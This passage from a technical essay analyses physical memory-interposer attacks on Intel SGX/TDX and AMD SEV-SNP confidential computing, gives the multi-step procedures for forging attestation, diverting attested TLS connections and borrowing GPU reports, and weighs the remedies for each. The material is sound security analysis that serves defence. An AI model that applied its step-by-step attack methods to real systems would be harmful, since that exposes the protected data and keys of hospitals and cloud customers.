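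For this reason, Intel claims only partial confidentiality against physical attackers. Its encryption protects against somebody who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not against somebody who watches it change. Where SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor read a guest's ciphertext, hostile software can build a dictionary without physical access.

Programmers can make the dictionary less useful by mixing random data into the values. Intel suggests putting random bits into the unused part of a block, or combining the value with a random number. Doing this only once just makes the dictionary larger, so the random data has to change with every write. This takes extra storage because the program must keep the random number to recover the value.

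### The cost of freshness for a terabyte

Processors usually provide freshness with a tree of tags. The processor computes an 8-byte tag for each 64-byte line of data and stores the tags in ordinary memory. Eight tags fill another 64-byte line, and the processor computes a tag for that line too. Each level has one eighth as many lines as the level below it, and the processor keeps the single line at the top on the chip. An attacker who rolls back a line of data must also roll back its tag, the tag of the line containing that tag, and so on up to the line on the chip, which the attacker cannot change.

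A terabyte contains 2⁴⁰ bytes. Divided into lines of 64 (2⁶) bytes, it has 2³⁴ lines, or about 17 billion. The comparison with a 128-megabyte enclave, the size that Intel's early SGX could protect, is as follows (in binary units, where a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes):

| | 128 MB enclave | 1 TB server |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of data | 2.1 million | 17.2 billion |
| Space for an 8-byte tag on each | 16 MB | 128 GB |
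| Levels in an eight-way tree | 7 | 12 |
| Space for the whole tree | About 18 MB | About 146 GB |

The tree is a seventh the size of the data in both cases, but in the larger system that is 146 gigabytes of memory that the server company has bought and can't rent out. The delay is a bigger problem, because if the processor holds only the top line on the chip, it has to fetch six more lines to check one line of the enclave, and eleven to check one line of the terabyte. A write has to update the same path.

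A cache can shorten the path, because the processor can stop at the first line it has already checked. This works much better for the small tree, because all its levels above the lowest two fit into less than 300 kilobytes, which a processor can easily cache. In the large tree, the three lowest levels together take up 146 gigabytes, so a program that reads from scattered addresses will keep fetching tree lines from memory.

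Early SGX accepted this overhead. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) explains that Intel's design trusts only the inside of the processor package and assumes that an attacker can read and alter the memory outside it. The tree held counters instead of hashes but had the same eight-way shape. Gueron's slides on the *Memory Encryption Engine* (2016) show that eight 56-bit counters and a 56-bit tag take up 504 of the 512 bits in a line. The counters prevented rollback, and because the processor also used them for encryption, writing the same value twice gave two different ciphertexts, which kept an attacker from building a dictionary of them.

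Intel kept SGX's protected memory area small to limit the overhead. *VAULT*, by Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian, puts its size at 128 megabytes and reports that larger programs had to keep moving pages in and out. *SecScale* (2024) gives a range of 128 to 256 megabytes and reports that Intel dropped this form of SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation processors.

For servers, Intel removed the tree. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) gives the engineering reasons. Customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which required more protected memory. Intel could have stored more counters on the chip, but protected memory grows only in proportion to that storage, so covering a terabyte with no more levels than a 128-megabyte enclave would take 8,192 times as much on-chip storage. Adding a level to the tree protects eight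 times as much memory but increases memory traffic. Without the tree, the only remaining delay is a small one for encryption.

In their comparison of the two designs, Johnson and colleagues show that the new one still protects confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hostile software. Against hardware attacks, it provides only limited confidentiality and no integrity or freshness. The protection against software comes mainly from access checks, including a bit in each line of memory that marks who wrote it. Intel says in its TDX white paper that TDX also does not defend against physical replay of memory. Intel had therefore already documented the gap that researchers later exploited in their attacks on these systems.

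### BadRAM and Battering RAM

The access checks work on addresses, so they fail if two addresses lead to the same place in memory (aliasing). If a guest owns one address and the hypervisor owns the other, the processor detects no conflict and lets both use the same memory.

BadRAM (2024) created such aliases by making a memory module appear larger than it was. Every module carries a small chip that reports its capacity to the processor at startup, and the researchers changed that report. The processor then used addresses with no memory of their own, and accesses to them went to memory that was already in use. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying that equipment costing less than $10 was enough to fake attestation reports and put backdoors into any virtual machine protected by SEV. AMD rated the flaw as medium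 severity.

heise online's *BadRAM* notes that the problem affected processors from both companies in principle but gave attackers more options on AMD's. Intel had been expecting aliases since it removed the tree. Johnson and colleagues describe trusted firmware that tests the whole of SGX's protected memory at startup to make sure that no two addresses overwrite each other. AMD responded to BadRAM with a similar check in firmware. This is a repair in the ordinary sense, because the check finds the false capacity before any protected workload starts, and the server company doesn't have to replace its processors or its memory.

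However, the firmware checks for memory aliases only at startup. KU Leuven, where part of the BadRAM team works, presented Battering RAM as evidence that the hardware was still exposed after the software fixes. Battering RAM uses an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and a memory module, that at first passes everything on unchanged. Once the firmware has found no aliases, the attacker switches the interposer to redirect some addresses to places the attacker controls. Repeating the check later wouldn't help much, because the attacker could turn off the redirection during the check.

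The interposer costs less than $50. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects SGX and SEV-SNP on all systems with DDR4, the older of the two memory types now common in servers. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the researchers could read and change any SGX enclave's memory in plaintext and falsify attestation on AMD machines.

The two results differ because SGX and SEV-SNP use encryption keys differently. Johnson and colleagues mention that all SGX enclaves on a machine share one key. An attacker can therefore save a line of ciphertext from a victim's enclave, put it back once the same address belongs to the attacker's own enclave, and have it decrypt correctly. SEV-SNP uses a separate key for each virtual machine, so ciphertext moved from one to another decrypts to noise, but an attacker can still replace a virtual machine's current data with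 its own older ciphertext.

The researchers told SecurityWeek that neither software nor firmware updates can fix the flaw. AMD announced no mitigation in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, and Intel declined to assign a CVE number. Both companies exclude attacks that require physical access from their threat models.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap in September 2025, at the same time as Battering RAM. Their interposer only records the ciphertext passing between the processor and a DDR4 module, and the attacker looks for repetitions in it.

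The target was the quoting enclave, the Intel program that signs the quotes for every protected workload on the machine. It signs with a method called ECDSA, in which each signature uses a new secret random number. Anyone who learns that number for one signature can calculate the signing key. The relation is

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n),

where d is the signing key, k is the secret random number, h is the hash of the message, r and s are the two halves of the signature, and n is a public constant. Everybody can see r, s and h, so the key is only as safe as k. Signing code typically processes k in small pieces with few possible values each, and those are the values for which an observer can build a dictionary.

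The usual defence of cryptographic code against side channels doesn't help here. Even if the code writes to the same address every time, the values differ, and the observer can tell their ciphertexts apart.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap attack needed less than $1,000 of hardware and less than 45 minutes to obtain a signing key. Intel's verification library accepted quotes that the researchers forged with that key. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* traces the flaw to the deterministic encryption and calls it a limitation of the hardware design. Intel gave the same response to WireTap as to Battering RAM.

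Four weeks later, the Georgia Tech and Purdue team, now working with the company Synkhronix, extended the method to DDR5, the memory type in current servers. This attack, TEE.fail, is more serious because TDX runs only on the newer processors that use DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 series as affected. The Hacker News (2025) again reports that the equipment costs under $1,000.

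A TDX machine is exposed because the quoting enclave, which runs under SGX, signs its attestation quotes. However well TDX isolates the developer's virtual machine, an attacker who gets the enclave's key can sign quotes for an unprotected machine, including quotes that support false claims about a GPU. On AMD processors, researchers extracted cryptographic keys from SEV-SNP machines that had ciphertext hiding switched on.

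TCB recovery works only if a newer version fixes the flaw. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, so a relying party gains no protection from this attack by raising its minimum firmware version. Intel can revoke a processor's certificate if it knows the key was stolen, but the theft is passive and leaves no trace in the machine's attestation evidence.

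A practical weakness of TEE.fail is that its bulky second-hand laboratory equipment could not keep up with DDR5, so the researchers had to slow down the memory bus. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that this makes the change easier to notice. TEE.fail also only reads memory. As of late 2025, nobody had shown an interposer that could alter the contents of DDR5 memory, and DDR5's new command format ruled out the address trick behind Battering RAM.

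### DDRop

DDRop, an attack that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, blocks writes to DDR5 memory so that the old data stays in place. Its interposer also keeps the processor from detecting the missing writes. In the hospital example, the attacker no longer needs to copy Monday's value and put it back, because blocking Tuesday's write leaves Monday's value in memory.

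The parts for one interposer system cost $159 when the researchers ordered enough for ten, excluding labour and development. The interposer runs at DDR5's normal speed, so reduced memory speed doesn't give the attack away as it does in TEE.fail. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data. The attacker needs control of the host software and brief physical access to the server once, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

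On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked the page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical addresses. Because a hostile hypervisor could give the virtual machine false translations, TDX encrypts these tables with the virtual machine's own key and lets only the TDX Module write to them. The attack exploits this arrangement in four steps.

1. The attacker, who controls the host, also launches a trust domain of their own, as any customer could.
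2. They arrange for a page of memory to hold data which, under that domain's key, decrypts to page-table entries of their choice.
3. The host asks the TDX Module to turn the page into a new page table for the domain. The module writes empty entries to it, and the interposer drops those writes.
4. The old data are still there and decrypt correctly, so the module now has a page table that the attacker wrote.

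This works every time and lets the attacker's domain map its memory onto any physical address in the machine, including other domains' memory and the control structures where the TDX Module keeps their settings and measurements.

The server company's TDX configuration determines what the attacker can do with that access. In the default mode, logical integrity, the processor checks only the bit that marks a line as belonging to a trust domain. The bit doesn't show which domain wrote the line, so a write from the attacker's domain to the hospital's memory passes the check. In the optional mode, cryptographic integrity, each line also has a tag. The processor computes the tag from the ciphertext, the address and a secret that belongs to the domain's key, and checks it on every read. Intel's paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others.

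Under logical integrity, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, as Fabricked did on AMD processors. The attacker can overwrite the victim's control structure only through the attacker's own domain, which encrypts data with a different key. When the TDX Module decrypts that data with the victim's key, the result is effectively random, so each attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of setting the debug bit, the same odds as in Fabricked. The chance that five attempts all fail is 1 in 32. Once the bit is set, the attacker copies the victim's memory and restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running and its attestation status doesn't change.

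AMD could stop Fabricked with firmware that checks a lock. DDRop leaves nothing unlocked that firmware could lock.

Cryptographic integrity prevents this attack on other customers. The tag on the attacker's ciphertext belongs to the attacker's key, so it doesn't match when the module reads the line with the victim's key. A random 28-bit tag would match about once in 268 million attempts. The attacker can't keep trying, because according to Intel, the processor shuts down the mode in which the TDX Module runs as soon as the module consumes a line with a bad tag.

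The stronger mode doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. Suppose the server company launches a modified copy of the developer's inference program that saves the weights to disk. Its measurement, MRTD, is wrong, so the key broker would refuse it. But this machine's control structure is encrypted under the machine's own key, and the false page table lets the machine write to that structure directly and replace its MRTD with the genuine program's. The memory controller encrypts the new value with the correct key and address and computes a valid tag. When the machine requests a report, the TDX Module copies the false MRTD into it, and the developer's broker receives the genuine program's measurement.

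The dropped write that started the attack also goes undetected in this mode. The processor stores each line's tag in the memory module alongside the line, so a dropped write leaves both the old data and the old tag in place, and they still match, as Monday's pair did.

This second result is more damaging for anyone who releases keys based on attestation. The debug attack requires the victim to be running on a server with an interposer. To forge a measurement, the attacker needs only one such server under their own control, and the developer's broker will send the key to it.

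SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the attack's effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but again said the attack was outside their threat models. The researchers believe a simple software patch is impossible. They have published the designs and attack code.

### What each remedy would stop

The table shows how well the available and proposed remedies work against the five attacks. WireTap and TEE.fail share a column because they exploit the same leak.

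| Remedy | BadRAM | Battering RAM | WireTap and TEE.fail | DDRop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias check at startup | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | Some time at startup |
| Cryptographic integrity | Detects data from another address or key | The same, but not replay | No effect | Protects other customers, not the measurement | Weaker error correction |
| Ciphertext hiding (AMD) | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | No effect on a physical probe | No effect | A Zen 5 processor |
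| Interposer detection at startup | Not relevant | Unlikely to notice it | May notice a slowed bus | Unlikely to notice it | Trusted firmware has to test the memory |
| Fresh random data in software | No effect | No effect | Protects the programs that use it | No effect | Rewritten programs, extra storage |
| Encryption with counters and a tree | Stops it | Stops it | Stops them | Stops it | New processors, memory and speed |

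Cryptographic integrity is the best option available on current Intel servers. Intel stores the integrity tags in the bits that memory modules reserve for error correction, so they take up no ordinary memory and need no extra memory traffic. This leaves fewer bits for correcting memory errors, which matters to a company that runs thousands of machines, and the weaker mode is the default.

Intel recommended this mode in response to Battering RAM, but owners of the affected servers would have to buy new ones to use it. Battering RAM works on DDR4, and Intel's announcement on TEE.fail describes Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeons. Intel lists the mode for fifth-generation Xeons and for Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, which use DDR5. On those servers, the mode helps somewhat against DDRop, and Intel says it also strengthens protection against software that induces memory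 errors, as in Rowhammer. It does not protect against TEE.fail, because adding a tag to a memory line doesn't change the line's ciphertext, so repeated values remain recognizable.

AMD's ciphertext hiding protects against software attacks that exploit repeated ciphertext, but not against a probe on the memory bus. AMD's *SNPeek* lists it among the features that Zen 5 processors offer against a hostile hypervisor. The hypervisor has to read ciphertext through the processor, which can block the read. A probe captures the ciphertext directly as it travels to the memory module, which is why TEE.fail could extract keys with the feature switched on.

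Detecting interposers at startup might need only firmware. If an interposer slows the bus, trusted firmware should be able to detect it by comparing the actual speed with the memory's rated speed. The ordinary boot firmware can't be relied on for this check, because the operator may have replaced it. The check would also miss Battering RAM, which behaves normally until after startup, and DDRop, which runs at full speed. Better tests might find some electrical trace of them, but an attacker can buy the same model of server and refine the interposer until it passes.

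Adding random data to what software writes to memory would be practical for small programs with valuable secrets. The quoting enclave is such a program, and Intel controls its code. If the enclave changed the random data with every write, extracting the attestation key as WireTap and TEE.fail did would become at least much harder. The developer could do the same for the code that handles the key to the weights. Nobody is likely to do this for a complete operating system and every program on it, and it does not protect against rollback.

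Counters protected by an integrity tree, as in early SGX, would stop all five attacks. Each write gets a new count and so a new ciphertext, which prevents a passive observer from building a dictionary. Data that arrive through an alias, or that are left in place by a dropped write, don't match the expected count. An observer would still see which addresses the processor uses and when, which reveals something about a program even without its data.

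An integrity tree over memory would not prevent every rollback. *CacheWarp* rolled back the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines using software alone. The hypervisor interrupted the guest and discarded changes that were still in the processor's cache, so the guest continued with old values. Because those changes never reached memory, the processor would not have counted them, and the tree would have detected nothing wrong. This flaw has to be fixed inside the processor.

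Researchers have looked for ways to ensure freshness with less overhead. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the interface between the processor and the memory module instead of building a tree over the contents. If both ends can authenticate what passes between them, they can detect a missing or repeated message without a dozen levels of tags. The design assumes that an attacker can tap or alter any connection outside the chip packages but can't open the packages themselves. That assumption covers every interposer described here, since none required opening a chip. But the memory chips then become part of the trusted computing base, and the server company needs new modules as well as new processors.

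Another possibility is to guarantee freshness only for the data that the TDX Module depends on. DDRop needed to roll back only a page table, not the victim's patient records. With 4-kilobyte pages and 8-byte entries, the lowest-level page tables for a terabyte take up about 2 gigabytes. An eight-way tree over 2 gigabytes has nine levels and needs less than 300 megabytes, compared with 146 gigabytes for the whole memory. The control structures would add little. This would block both TDX attacks that De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated, with a small fraction of the overhead. An attacker could still roll back a customer's own data, such as the doctor's permission at address 5000. It would also require changing the memory controller, so it could protect only servers with new processors.

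## Attestation that does not identify the machine

An attacker who extracts an attestation key from one server can use it to sign quotes on any computer, and clients will usually accept them because they trust every processor the chip maker has certified. The theft can therefore harm people who have never used that server. The amount of harm depends on what they expected a quote to prove.

Before the hospital sends patient records, it may want to know that a genuine TEE will receive them, that the TEE runs the developer's published program, and that the machine belongs to the server company the developer hired. An ordinary quote shows that the TEE is genuine and which program it runs, but not who owns the machine.

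An ordinary TLS certificate has the opposite weakness. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, a talk to the IETF's attestation group, compare what each kind of statement contains:

certificate = sign(certificate authority's key, server's name ‖ server's long-term public key)

evidence = sign(attestation key, measurements ‖ server's temporary public key)

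The certificate shows which service holds a key and the evidence shows which software holds a key, but neither shows both.

### Two protocols that drop the server's name

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026) analyses two protocols that send evidence in place of the usual certificate. In Intel's RA-TLS, the server produces the evidence before the handshake. In TLS-a, an IETF draft, it does so during the handshake and includes a nonce from the client. In both, the server signs the handshake with a temporary key that appears in the evidence. The client never checks the server's name, so an attacker can redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

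*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) uses ProVerif, the protocol analyser later used to find the relay attacks, to test TLS-a and Interoperable RA-TLS, a common version of Intel's protocol. Both protect the evidence against tampering. TLS-a passes the freshness test because it uses a nonce, but RA-TLS fails it. Both fail server authentication, which the paper defines as a guarantee that when a client finishes a handshake with what it takes to be a certain server, that server recently took part and the two agree on the details of the connection.

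The authentication goal was supposed to hold unless the attestation key or the server's temporary key had leaked, or the cryptography was weak. Both protocols fail this goal, so a client can connect to the wrong server even if no key has been stolen.

Whether that matters by itself is disputed. The other server is a genuine TEE running the same program, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, regards the diversion as a threat only if somebody can physically attack that machine. This is reasonable for a customer who cares only about secrecy, but not for a hospital that must keep its records in one country. Sardar (2025), in a later talk with the same title as the one to the attestation group, points out that customers of public clouds have to trust the provider about which machine they are using and where it is.

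### A diversion with one stolen key

A stolen attestation key makes the attack much more serious. Suppose the developer's program runs on server A and the attacker owns machine B, which has a genuine Intel processor.

1. The attacker extracts B's attestation key and looks up the measurement that the developer has published.
2. The hospital's software opens a connection to the medical service. The attacker controls part of the network and redirects the connection to B.
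3. B generates a temporary key pair. It writes evidence that contains the published measurement, the hospital's nonce and its own public key, and signs this evidence with the stolen key. B doesn't need to run an enclave at all.
4. The hospital's software follows the certificates to Intel's root. It finds the right measurement and a fresh nonce, and the public key in the evidence is the one B used for the handshake.
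5. The hospital sends the records, and the attacker reads them.

In this attack, the attacker writes the evidence, so binding it to the connection doesn't help either. A would have produced the evidence in a relay attack, but here A takes no part, and its operator may never learn that a client tried to reach it.

According to the talk to the attestation group, the attack requires an attestation key stolen from any machine in the world whose certificate the chip maker has not yet revoked. Stealing a key does not always require physical access. The researchers cite Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted keys from SGX by exploiting speculative execution.

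Sardar (2026) says in an IETF draft, *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, that TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM have exploited diversion attacks in practice since he reported them to the TLS group in February 2025. This is too strong, since BadRAM became public in 2024, before his report. More importantly, those teams mainly forged evidence that a verifier accepts. That is the difficult part of a diversion, but redirecting somebody's connection is a separate step. Their work does show that the AsiaCCS analysis is realistic in assuming a stolen key.

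The IETF and the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group have acknowledged the attacks, according to *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar's abstract for a talk on the paper.

### How far the damage spreads

One reply is that no attestation scheme can survive the loss of its signing key, so the researchers have assumed the failure that attestation depends on avoiding. Sakurai makes a similar argument about unknown flaws in the trusted computing base, which would compromise the TEE itself and make further discussion pointless.

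The reply is correct about B, the machine that lost its key, because no protocol can make B's quotes trustworthy. But it does not excuse these designs, since the hospital was trying to reach A, which was not compromised. Somebody who steals the private key of one bank's website can impersonate only that bank, whereas somebody who steals B's attestation key can impersonate every service whose clients accept any genuine processor. A better protocol could confine the damage to services that actually use B.

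The size of the problem depends on N, the number of machines whose evidence a verifier accepts. If each machine has a chance p of losing its key, and the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker has at least one usable key is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million, a verifier that accepts a million machines has a 63 per cent chance of being exposed, compared with about 0.02 per cent for a verifier with an allow-list of 200. These numbers are only an illustration, and they understate the risk of the longer list because attackers don't have to rely on chance. Anyone can buy a server, take it home and attach an interposer. A verifier that accepts every genuine processor will accept that one too, and the chance that the processor's key is stolen is close to 1. An allow-list helps mainly by preventing the attacker from choosing the machine.

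A processor can be dangerous in this way even if its key has not leaked. In Fabricked and DDRop, genuine hardware signed a false measurement, which is as hard for a remote verifier to detect as a forged signature. An allow-list also excludes such machines if the attacker keeps them outside the provider's data centre.

Some blockchain networks have the largest possible N because they let anyone join with their own hardware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test network of one of them, Secret Network, and received its consensus seed. All of Secret Network's validating nodes keep the same master key in their enclaves, so one false node can expose the secrets of all the honest ones. The WireTap team recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary parties as trusted nodes.

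The developer's key broker is exposed in the same way if it accepts any genuine processor. Here the attacker doesn't have to divert a connection, because B can contact the broker directly.

### Borrowed GPU reports

The same weakness exists inside a single server. Valid reports from a processor and a GPU don't show that the two are in the same machine. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's GPUs do not tie their reports to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can therefore present a report from a GPU that is not doing the work.

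In a conference poster on their TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extracting the provisioning certification key from an Intel machine. This key certifies the machine's attestation key, so the team could create its own attestation keys and sign TDX quotes without Intel's quoting enclave. An attacker with such a key can deceive a verifier.

1. The attacker runs the AI program in an ordinary virtual machine with an unprotected GPU.
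2. They forge a TDX quote which claims that the program is in a trust domain with the expected measurements.
3. When the verifier sends a nonce for the GPU, they forward it to a GPU in another computer that really is in confidential mode. That GPU signs a genuine report.
4. The verifier finds both reports valid and releases the weights or the data to the unprotected machine.

The team attacked two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for data analysis, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection. The team told SecurityWeek they could break GPU attestation because NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on confidential virtual machines as its trust anchor.

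The GPU's report was true, but it described a GPU in another computer. Nobody extracted a key from an NVIDIA chip. A verifier normally relies on the measured software in the protected virtual machine to check the GPU, but that software may not exist if the processor's quote is false.

If the processor is sound, the measured software can link the GPU's report to the processor's. After the driver sets up its encrypted session with the GPU, the software obtains the GPU's report, checks that the GPU at the other end of the session signed it, and puts a hash of the report into REPORTDATA. The processor then signs that hash together with the measurements, so the hospital can conclude that the measured program is using that GPU. CENSUS relied on a similar chain in its test on Google Cloud.

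Deriving the GPU's nonce from the virtual machine's public key is less useful. This prevents anyone from reusing a report made for another virtual machine, but the attacker in step 3 can submit any nonce to the borrowed GPU, which signs it without checking where it came from.

None of these ties protects against a forged quote, because the attacker can write the expected hash into it. NVIDIA could change the GPU's report to identify the GPU's current session. The attacker would then have to use a genuine confidential GPU, but could still operate it from an unprotected virtual machine and read the patient records there before encrypting them for the GPU. The GPU could check the processor's evidence first, but the forged quote would pass that check too.

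*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that a Blackwell GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Withholding the keys doesn't stop the attack either, because the attacker needs only a signature from the borrowed GPU and never opens a working session with it.

The remaining option is for the provider to record which GPUs are installed with each processor, listing the GPUs' certificates alongside the processor's identifier. Verifiers would accept only the listed combinations. They would reject an attacker using a key from an outside machine because that machine's processor identifier would not be on the list. An attacker with a key stolen from a listed server would also need a report from one of that server's GPUs. The provider would have to update the list whenever it replaced a GPU.

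### Keeping the server's certificate

The AsiaCCS paper proposes to remedy the missing name by adding attestation to ordinary server authentication instead of replacing it. The hospital's software checks both the evidence and a certificate that names the medical service. An attacker who has B's attestation key then also needs the private key for the service's certificate.

This is awkward to do inside the handshake because the server has to prove that it holds two keys, the long-term key in the certificate and the temporary key in the evidence, and the TLS message that carries this proof has room for only one signature. Sardar tested five designs that get around this limit, including one that sends the message twice and one that adds a new message for attestation. In ProVerif, all five authenticate the server, but only one also ties the evidence to the handshake key.

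Attesting after the handshake avoids changing TLS, because the server has already authenticated itself with its certificate in the normal way. The certificate also prevents diversion, because B can't complete the handshake without the certificate's private key. Sardar credits this protection to the link between the evidence and the connection's keys, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the link doesn't stop somebody with a stolen attestation key. The link is still necessary to prevent relay attacks.

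The new parties to trust are the certificate authority and whoever keeps the private key. The keeper is the harder problem. If the server company keeps the key on an ordinary machine, a dishonest administrator can copy it, and the certificate no longer protects the hospital from the company. To prevent this, the developer might encrypt the key and have its broker release it only to attested virtual machines. But Sardar and colleagues show that a broker that checks only measurements will also release it to the compromised machine. B presents forged evidence to the broker, receives the key, and can then impersonate A completely. Sardar and colleagues raise the question of who owns the long-term key and list how to provision it as an open problem.

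The certificate does not affect the privacy of machine identifiers. It names a service, and that name can stay the same when the developer moves to another server.

### Hardware identifiers and lists of machines

A verifier could instead check which processor it is dealing with. Evidence formats have fields for identifying the platform and its owner, but according to Sardar and colleagues these are typically null. Filling them in is not enough, because the hospital cannot know which identifier to expect. If it asks the operator, a dishonest operator can give it the identifier of the compromised machine.

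The identifier has to come from something the attacker can't rewrite. Intel's certificate for each processor contains a number called the PPID, and this certificate normally accompanies the quote. If the attacker signs with a key from machine B, the certificates behind the signature contain B's number. On AMD machines, the chip's identifier is also a field in the report, where someone with a stolen key can write any number. To guard against stolen keys, a verifier has to check that field against the identifier in AMD's certificate for the key.

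An allow-list gives the number a meaning, but whoever maintains the list, usually the provider in a public cloud, becomes a trusted party. Chuang and colleagues suggest lists of processors in physically secure locations, and report that several blockchain deployments are introducing such lists or checks on a machine's location. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that do not fully trust each other, keeps a shared register that links chip identifiers to places. Sakurai describes its admission procedure as expensive. Members may visit the machine or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition, so no member can add a machine alone.

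Identifiers reduce privacy. Two customers who compare numbers can learn that they used the same processor, and a published list shows how many confidential servers a provider has. If the list also gives locations, an attacker can use it to choose which building to target. A machine may also remain recognizable by its number after the provider has sold it.

### TEE Anchor and other endorsements by the owner

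TEE Anchor replaces the list with certificates. An administrator takes evidence from each machine, checks it against the chip maker's root certificate and extracts the chip identifier. The organisation then signs a certificate containing that identifier. A verifier performs normal attestation, then checks that the identifier in the organisation's certificate matches the one in the evidence or in the chip maker's certificates. The scheme covers SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA. Sakurai uses the chip identifier because attestation keys change with every firmware update, and the organisation would otherwise have to issue new certificates each time.

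In the prototype, the check added 5.2 milliseconds, or about 36 per cent, to the time taken to verify a TDX quote, and 5.5 milliseconds for SGX. Only the Intel measurements can be compared directly with ordinary verification, and the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. An organisation can revoke its own certificate when it sells a machine or suspects a theft, without waiting for the chip maker.

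The organisation's certificate shows who manages a machine, so the hospital has to trust that organisation's guards, staff and suppliers. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. TEE Anchor therefore protects the hospital from the owner of a garage but not from the server company. Confidential computing was supposed to remove the need to trust that company, but the hospital now relies on it to vouch for the hardware. The company could endorse a server with an interposer already attached.

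Sakurai also claims that TEE Anchor mitigates relay attacks, assuming that a private key can leave an enclave only through a physical attack or flaws outside the scheme's scope. StackWarp recovered a private key with software alone, and an organisation's endorsement would not have stopped it. Clients still need evidence that depends on their own connection.

How much privacy is lost depends on how the organisation distributes the certificates, which Sakurai does not specify. If it publishes all of them, it discloses its fleet. It could instead have each machine send its own certificate with its evidence, so that a client sees only the identifier of the machine it is using. On Intel machines, the client normally receives that identifier anyway.

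Intel has a very similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs a different number taken from the same Intel certificate. Intel already distributes it with its attestation software, but it works only for SGX and TDX. AMD lets registered cloud providers replace a processor's own signing key with one called a VLEK, whose certificate identifies the provider. This is better for privacy because a verifier can recognize the provider without knowing which chip it is using. But AMD derives this key from a seed that belongs to the provider, not to the chip. A key stolen from one machine might therefore work for much of the provider's fleet, and an allow-list of chips could not limit the damage.

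Data Center Execution Assurance, a 2025 proposal, uses a TPM to connect the confidential virtual machine to the provider's hardware. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's own vulnerabilities and several hundred milliseconds per quote. SPIRE, a system that issues identities to programs, can hide the chip from clients because a central server checks the evidence and sends them only the result. The clients then have to trust that the server checked properly.

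| Remedy | New party to trust | Effect on the privacy of machine identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Server certificate alongside attestation | Certificate authority and keeper of the private key | None |
| Hardware identifier without a list | Whoever tells the client which number to expect | Every client can recognize the machine |
| Provider's list of machines | Provider, or the group that maintains the list | Readers of the list learn the provider's fleet |
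| TEE Anchor | Organisation that signs the certificates | Clients see one machine's identifier, or the whole fleet's if the organisation publishes everything |
| AMD's provider key | Cloud provider | The client need not learn the chip's identifier |

### What existing chips allow

All these remedies work on processors already in use, although AMD's key is available only to cloud providers. Server certificates are the easiest to introduce because nearly every service has one, and a client that adds attestation only has to keep checking the certificate. A hardware identifier without a list is hardly worth deploying. TEE Anchor needs an additional check by the verifier and an organisation willing to issue certificates, but no change to hardware or firmware. The record of GPUs and processors could also use existing identity keys, but TEE Anchor does not include GPUs, so a provider would have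 to build the GPU part itself.

The key broker is the best place for the medical model's developer to start, because the developer already controls it and Intel's certificate normally arrives with each quote. The server company could give the developer a private list of the machines in the contract, which patients and hospitals would never see, and the broker would refuse any others. If the broker applied the same rule to the private key for the service's certificate, B could no longer obtain that key with a forged quote. The hospital's software would then need only the usual certificate check and evidence tied to its connection to turn away a machine outside the contract.

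## Whether physical attacks can be left out of the threat model

A private list of approved machines keeps out an attacker using a server in their own garage, but the approved machines are in the server company's building, and the company decides who may open them. WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop all require someone to attach a small circuit to a server's memory. Intel and AMD say they don't promise protection against this. If that exclusion is fair, the building's guards are responsible for preventing these attacks. If it isn't, a customer such as a hospital has bought protection that the server company can remove in a few minutes.

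### The vendors' argument

On 28 October 2025, the day TEE.fail became public, AMD announced that it planned no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel wrote that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". In that earlier statement, on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it was not issuing a CVE because it had documented the limits of its memory encryption against physical attackers in 2021. It also advised relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and said machine owners can help by showing during attestation which platform certificates they hold.

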